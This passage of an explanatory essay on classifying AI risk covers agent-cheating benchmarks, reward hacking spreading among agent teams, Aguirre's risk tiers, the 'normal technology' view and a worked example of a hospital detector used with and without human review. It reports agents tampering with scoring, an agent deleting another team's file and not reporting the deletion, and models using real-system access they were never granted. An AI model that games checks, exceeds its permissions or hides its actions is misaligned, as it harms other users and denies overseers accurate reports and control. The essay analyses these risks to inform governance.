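Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

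| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In 1,000 such runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about eight times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times. All six are general models working as agents, so a risk assessment based only on that category would miss this difference. The 25 scenarios can't represent everything agents do, but Gray Swan's choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

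A low risk score for an agent tested alone may not hold when it works with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated themselves. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

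These agents did not need a hidden long-term goal to spread bad behaviour. A company that runs agents in large teams should therefore test the team as well as the model, and keep rejected work where other agents can't read it.

### Rating systems on more than one dimension

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) rates a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence separately and argues that the most acute risks come from systems that are strong in all three. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out complex or many-step actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best.

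Aguirre assigns each system a risk tier equal to its number of strong ratings. Systems in tier 1 may need an approved safety case, depending on their use. Tier 2 adds registration and independent audits, and tier 3 requires approval before training. Models that exceed a cap on computing power would fall into a further tier and be prohibited until countries agreed otherwise. Aguirre rates driverless cars as strong in autonomy and weak in generality, and GPT-4 as strong only in generality. The other ratings below apply the same definitions.

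| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule detector | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| Waymo car | Strong | Weak | Strong | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra as an agent | Strong | Strong | Strong | At least 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra answering questions | Strong | Strong | Strong | At least 3 |

GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same rating in both uses because the definition of autonomy includes what someone could easily make a system do. This is sensible if companies tend to turn tools into agents, since a rating based only on today's use could soon be out of date. Under this definition, the rating doesn't show whether a person currently approves the model's actions.

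Aguirre would use the same dimensions to decide who pays for harm. Developers of systems strong in all three would be liable even if nobody could prove negligence. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim an exemption. A driverless car would remain under existing road regulation, and a chatbot would count as passive only if modest changes couldn't turn it into an agent.

Counting strong ratings works well for loss of control, because autonomy, generality and intelligence all make the instrumental-goal argument more applicable. It works less well for misuse, because a face recognition program is in tier 1 whether it unlocks a phone or searches a national database. How strictly each use is regulated then depends on how regulators apply the words "risk and use" in the tier 1 requirements.

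The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Bengio, instead sorts risks by the kind of harm, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. This makes it easier to see that a chatbot can be dangerous without being an agent. But the report covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes face recognition programs and nodule detectors.

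Grey and Segerie add a scale of severity, from harm to individuals up to catastrophes humanity could never recover from. The scale helps explain some disagreements about the argument's last claim. Someone worried about wrongful arrests and someone worried about human extinction can agree about everything a face recognition program does and still disagree about whether its risk is "little".

Auditors need risk categories they can test. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) counts at least 74 existing lists of AI risks and says that almost all of them only name the risks. One of its own ten main categories is agentic AI, included because the major regulations predate companies' widespread use of agents.

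One grading method can give the same failure rate different severity ratings. A model gets the worst rating if it reveals personal details from its training data in 30% of trials. For details that someone typed into the conversation, the threshold is 60%, because that person had some idea of the exposure. By the same reasoning, a detector's false alarms matter more if nobody checks them.

One difficulty with treating agents separately is that people use the term "agentic AI" mainly for software. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) illustrates the term with a program that books a trip instead of just planning one. The review found only one formal framework written for such systems, which Singapore published in January 2026. It leaves out driverless cars, drones and military equipment because different rules govern them. That is a reasonable limit for a review, but a Waymo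 car is as much an agent as a program that books flights, and a regulator who relied on the term could overlook it.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

Some researchers think the attention to agents and loss of control is misplaced. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because organisations need time to change how they work. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm.

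In reply to the instrumental-goal argument, they say that nobody would give a system power over something important until it had proved reliable in less important jobs. A system that misread its instructions badly enough to seize power to make paperclips would fail at those jobs first. They recommend familiar controls, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each program only the access it needs.

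They also doubt that making models safer can prevent much misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so the better defences are email filters and security checks at the receiving end. The Detroit settlement took the same approach by changing what the police could do with a match without changing the program.

Waymo's experience supports this view. The company has spent many years introducing its cars, and a regulator could still take them off freeways when they failed. The false police tip also supports the view, because the police handled it with an ordinary spam check.

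The incidents during cybersecurity testing fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. Those models got access to real systems through a misunderstanding, without anyone deciding they were reliable enough for it, and then used it. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that better isolation, which is one of the normal controls, would have prevented this. But their argument depends on organisations applying such controls consistently, and Gwern's economic argument gives a reason to doubt that they will, since every approval and restriction takes time.

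AI systems have also proved famous mathematical conjectures since the essay appeared. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, which is about adoption rather than ability. It would count against the forecast if organisations handed important decisions to agents before testing them properly, and a hospital could do that even with a very simple program.

### One detector, with and without review

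Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have lung cancer. Its detector flags 85% of those with cancer and 20% of those without, rates close to those in the FDA document for eyonis LCS. The detector therefore flags 85 people with cancer and misses 15, and it also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 people without cancer.

In one arrangement, a radiologist reads every scan alongside the detector's report and decides who needs another scan. Suppose the radiologist rejects nine-tenths of the false alarms, wrongly rejects five of the 85 cancers the detector found, and finds nine of the 15 it missed. The hospital then follows up 85 − 5 + 9 = 89 cancers and sends 198 people without cancer for another scan.

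In the other arrangement, a script books another scan for everyone the detector flags, and nobody reads the remaining scans. The detector has the same weights, threshold and error rates as before.

| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers followed up | 89 | 85 |
| Unnecessary scans | 198 | 1,980 |
| Unnecessary scans if a fault doubles the false alarms | 396 | 3,960 |
| Who could notice a broken rib | The radiologist | Nobody |
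| How to stop it | Ignore the report | Switch off the script |

The radiologist's error rates are invented, and the calculation ignores any false alarms that the radiologist adds. But the largest difference arises because a false alarm that the radiologist rejects takes a little time, whereas one that the script acts on exposes a healthy person to radiation and worry. If the script booked operations instead of scans, a false alarm would do far more harm.

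A fault would also take longer to find without review. If a new scanner made the detector flag twice as many healthy people, a radiologist could see on the first day that the marks were wrong. The script would keep booking appointments until somebody noticed that the scanning department was full and looked into why. Missed cancers would be even harder to find, because people the detector cleared would have no further tests until they fell ill.

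Loss of control is hardly more likely in one arrangement than in the other, because the script would not resist being deleted. Aguirre's scheme would keep the detector in tier 1, since booking a scan is too simple an action to count as strong autonomy. But the risk to patients has still increased a great deal.

The review protects patients only if the radiologist really does it. A radiologist who accepted every mark and looked nowhere else would follow up 85 cancers and order 1,980 unnecessary scans, as the script would. The hospital can check for this by counting how often the radiologist overrules the detector. In this example, a careful radiologist would overrule it for about 1,790 of the 2,065 people it flagged. If the hospital found only a few such cases in its records, it should assess the detector as if nobody were reviewing its results.
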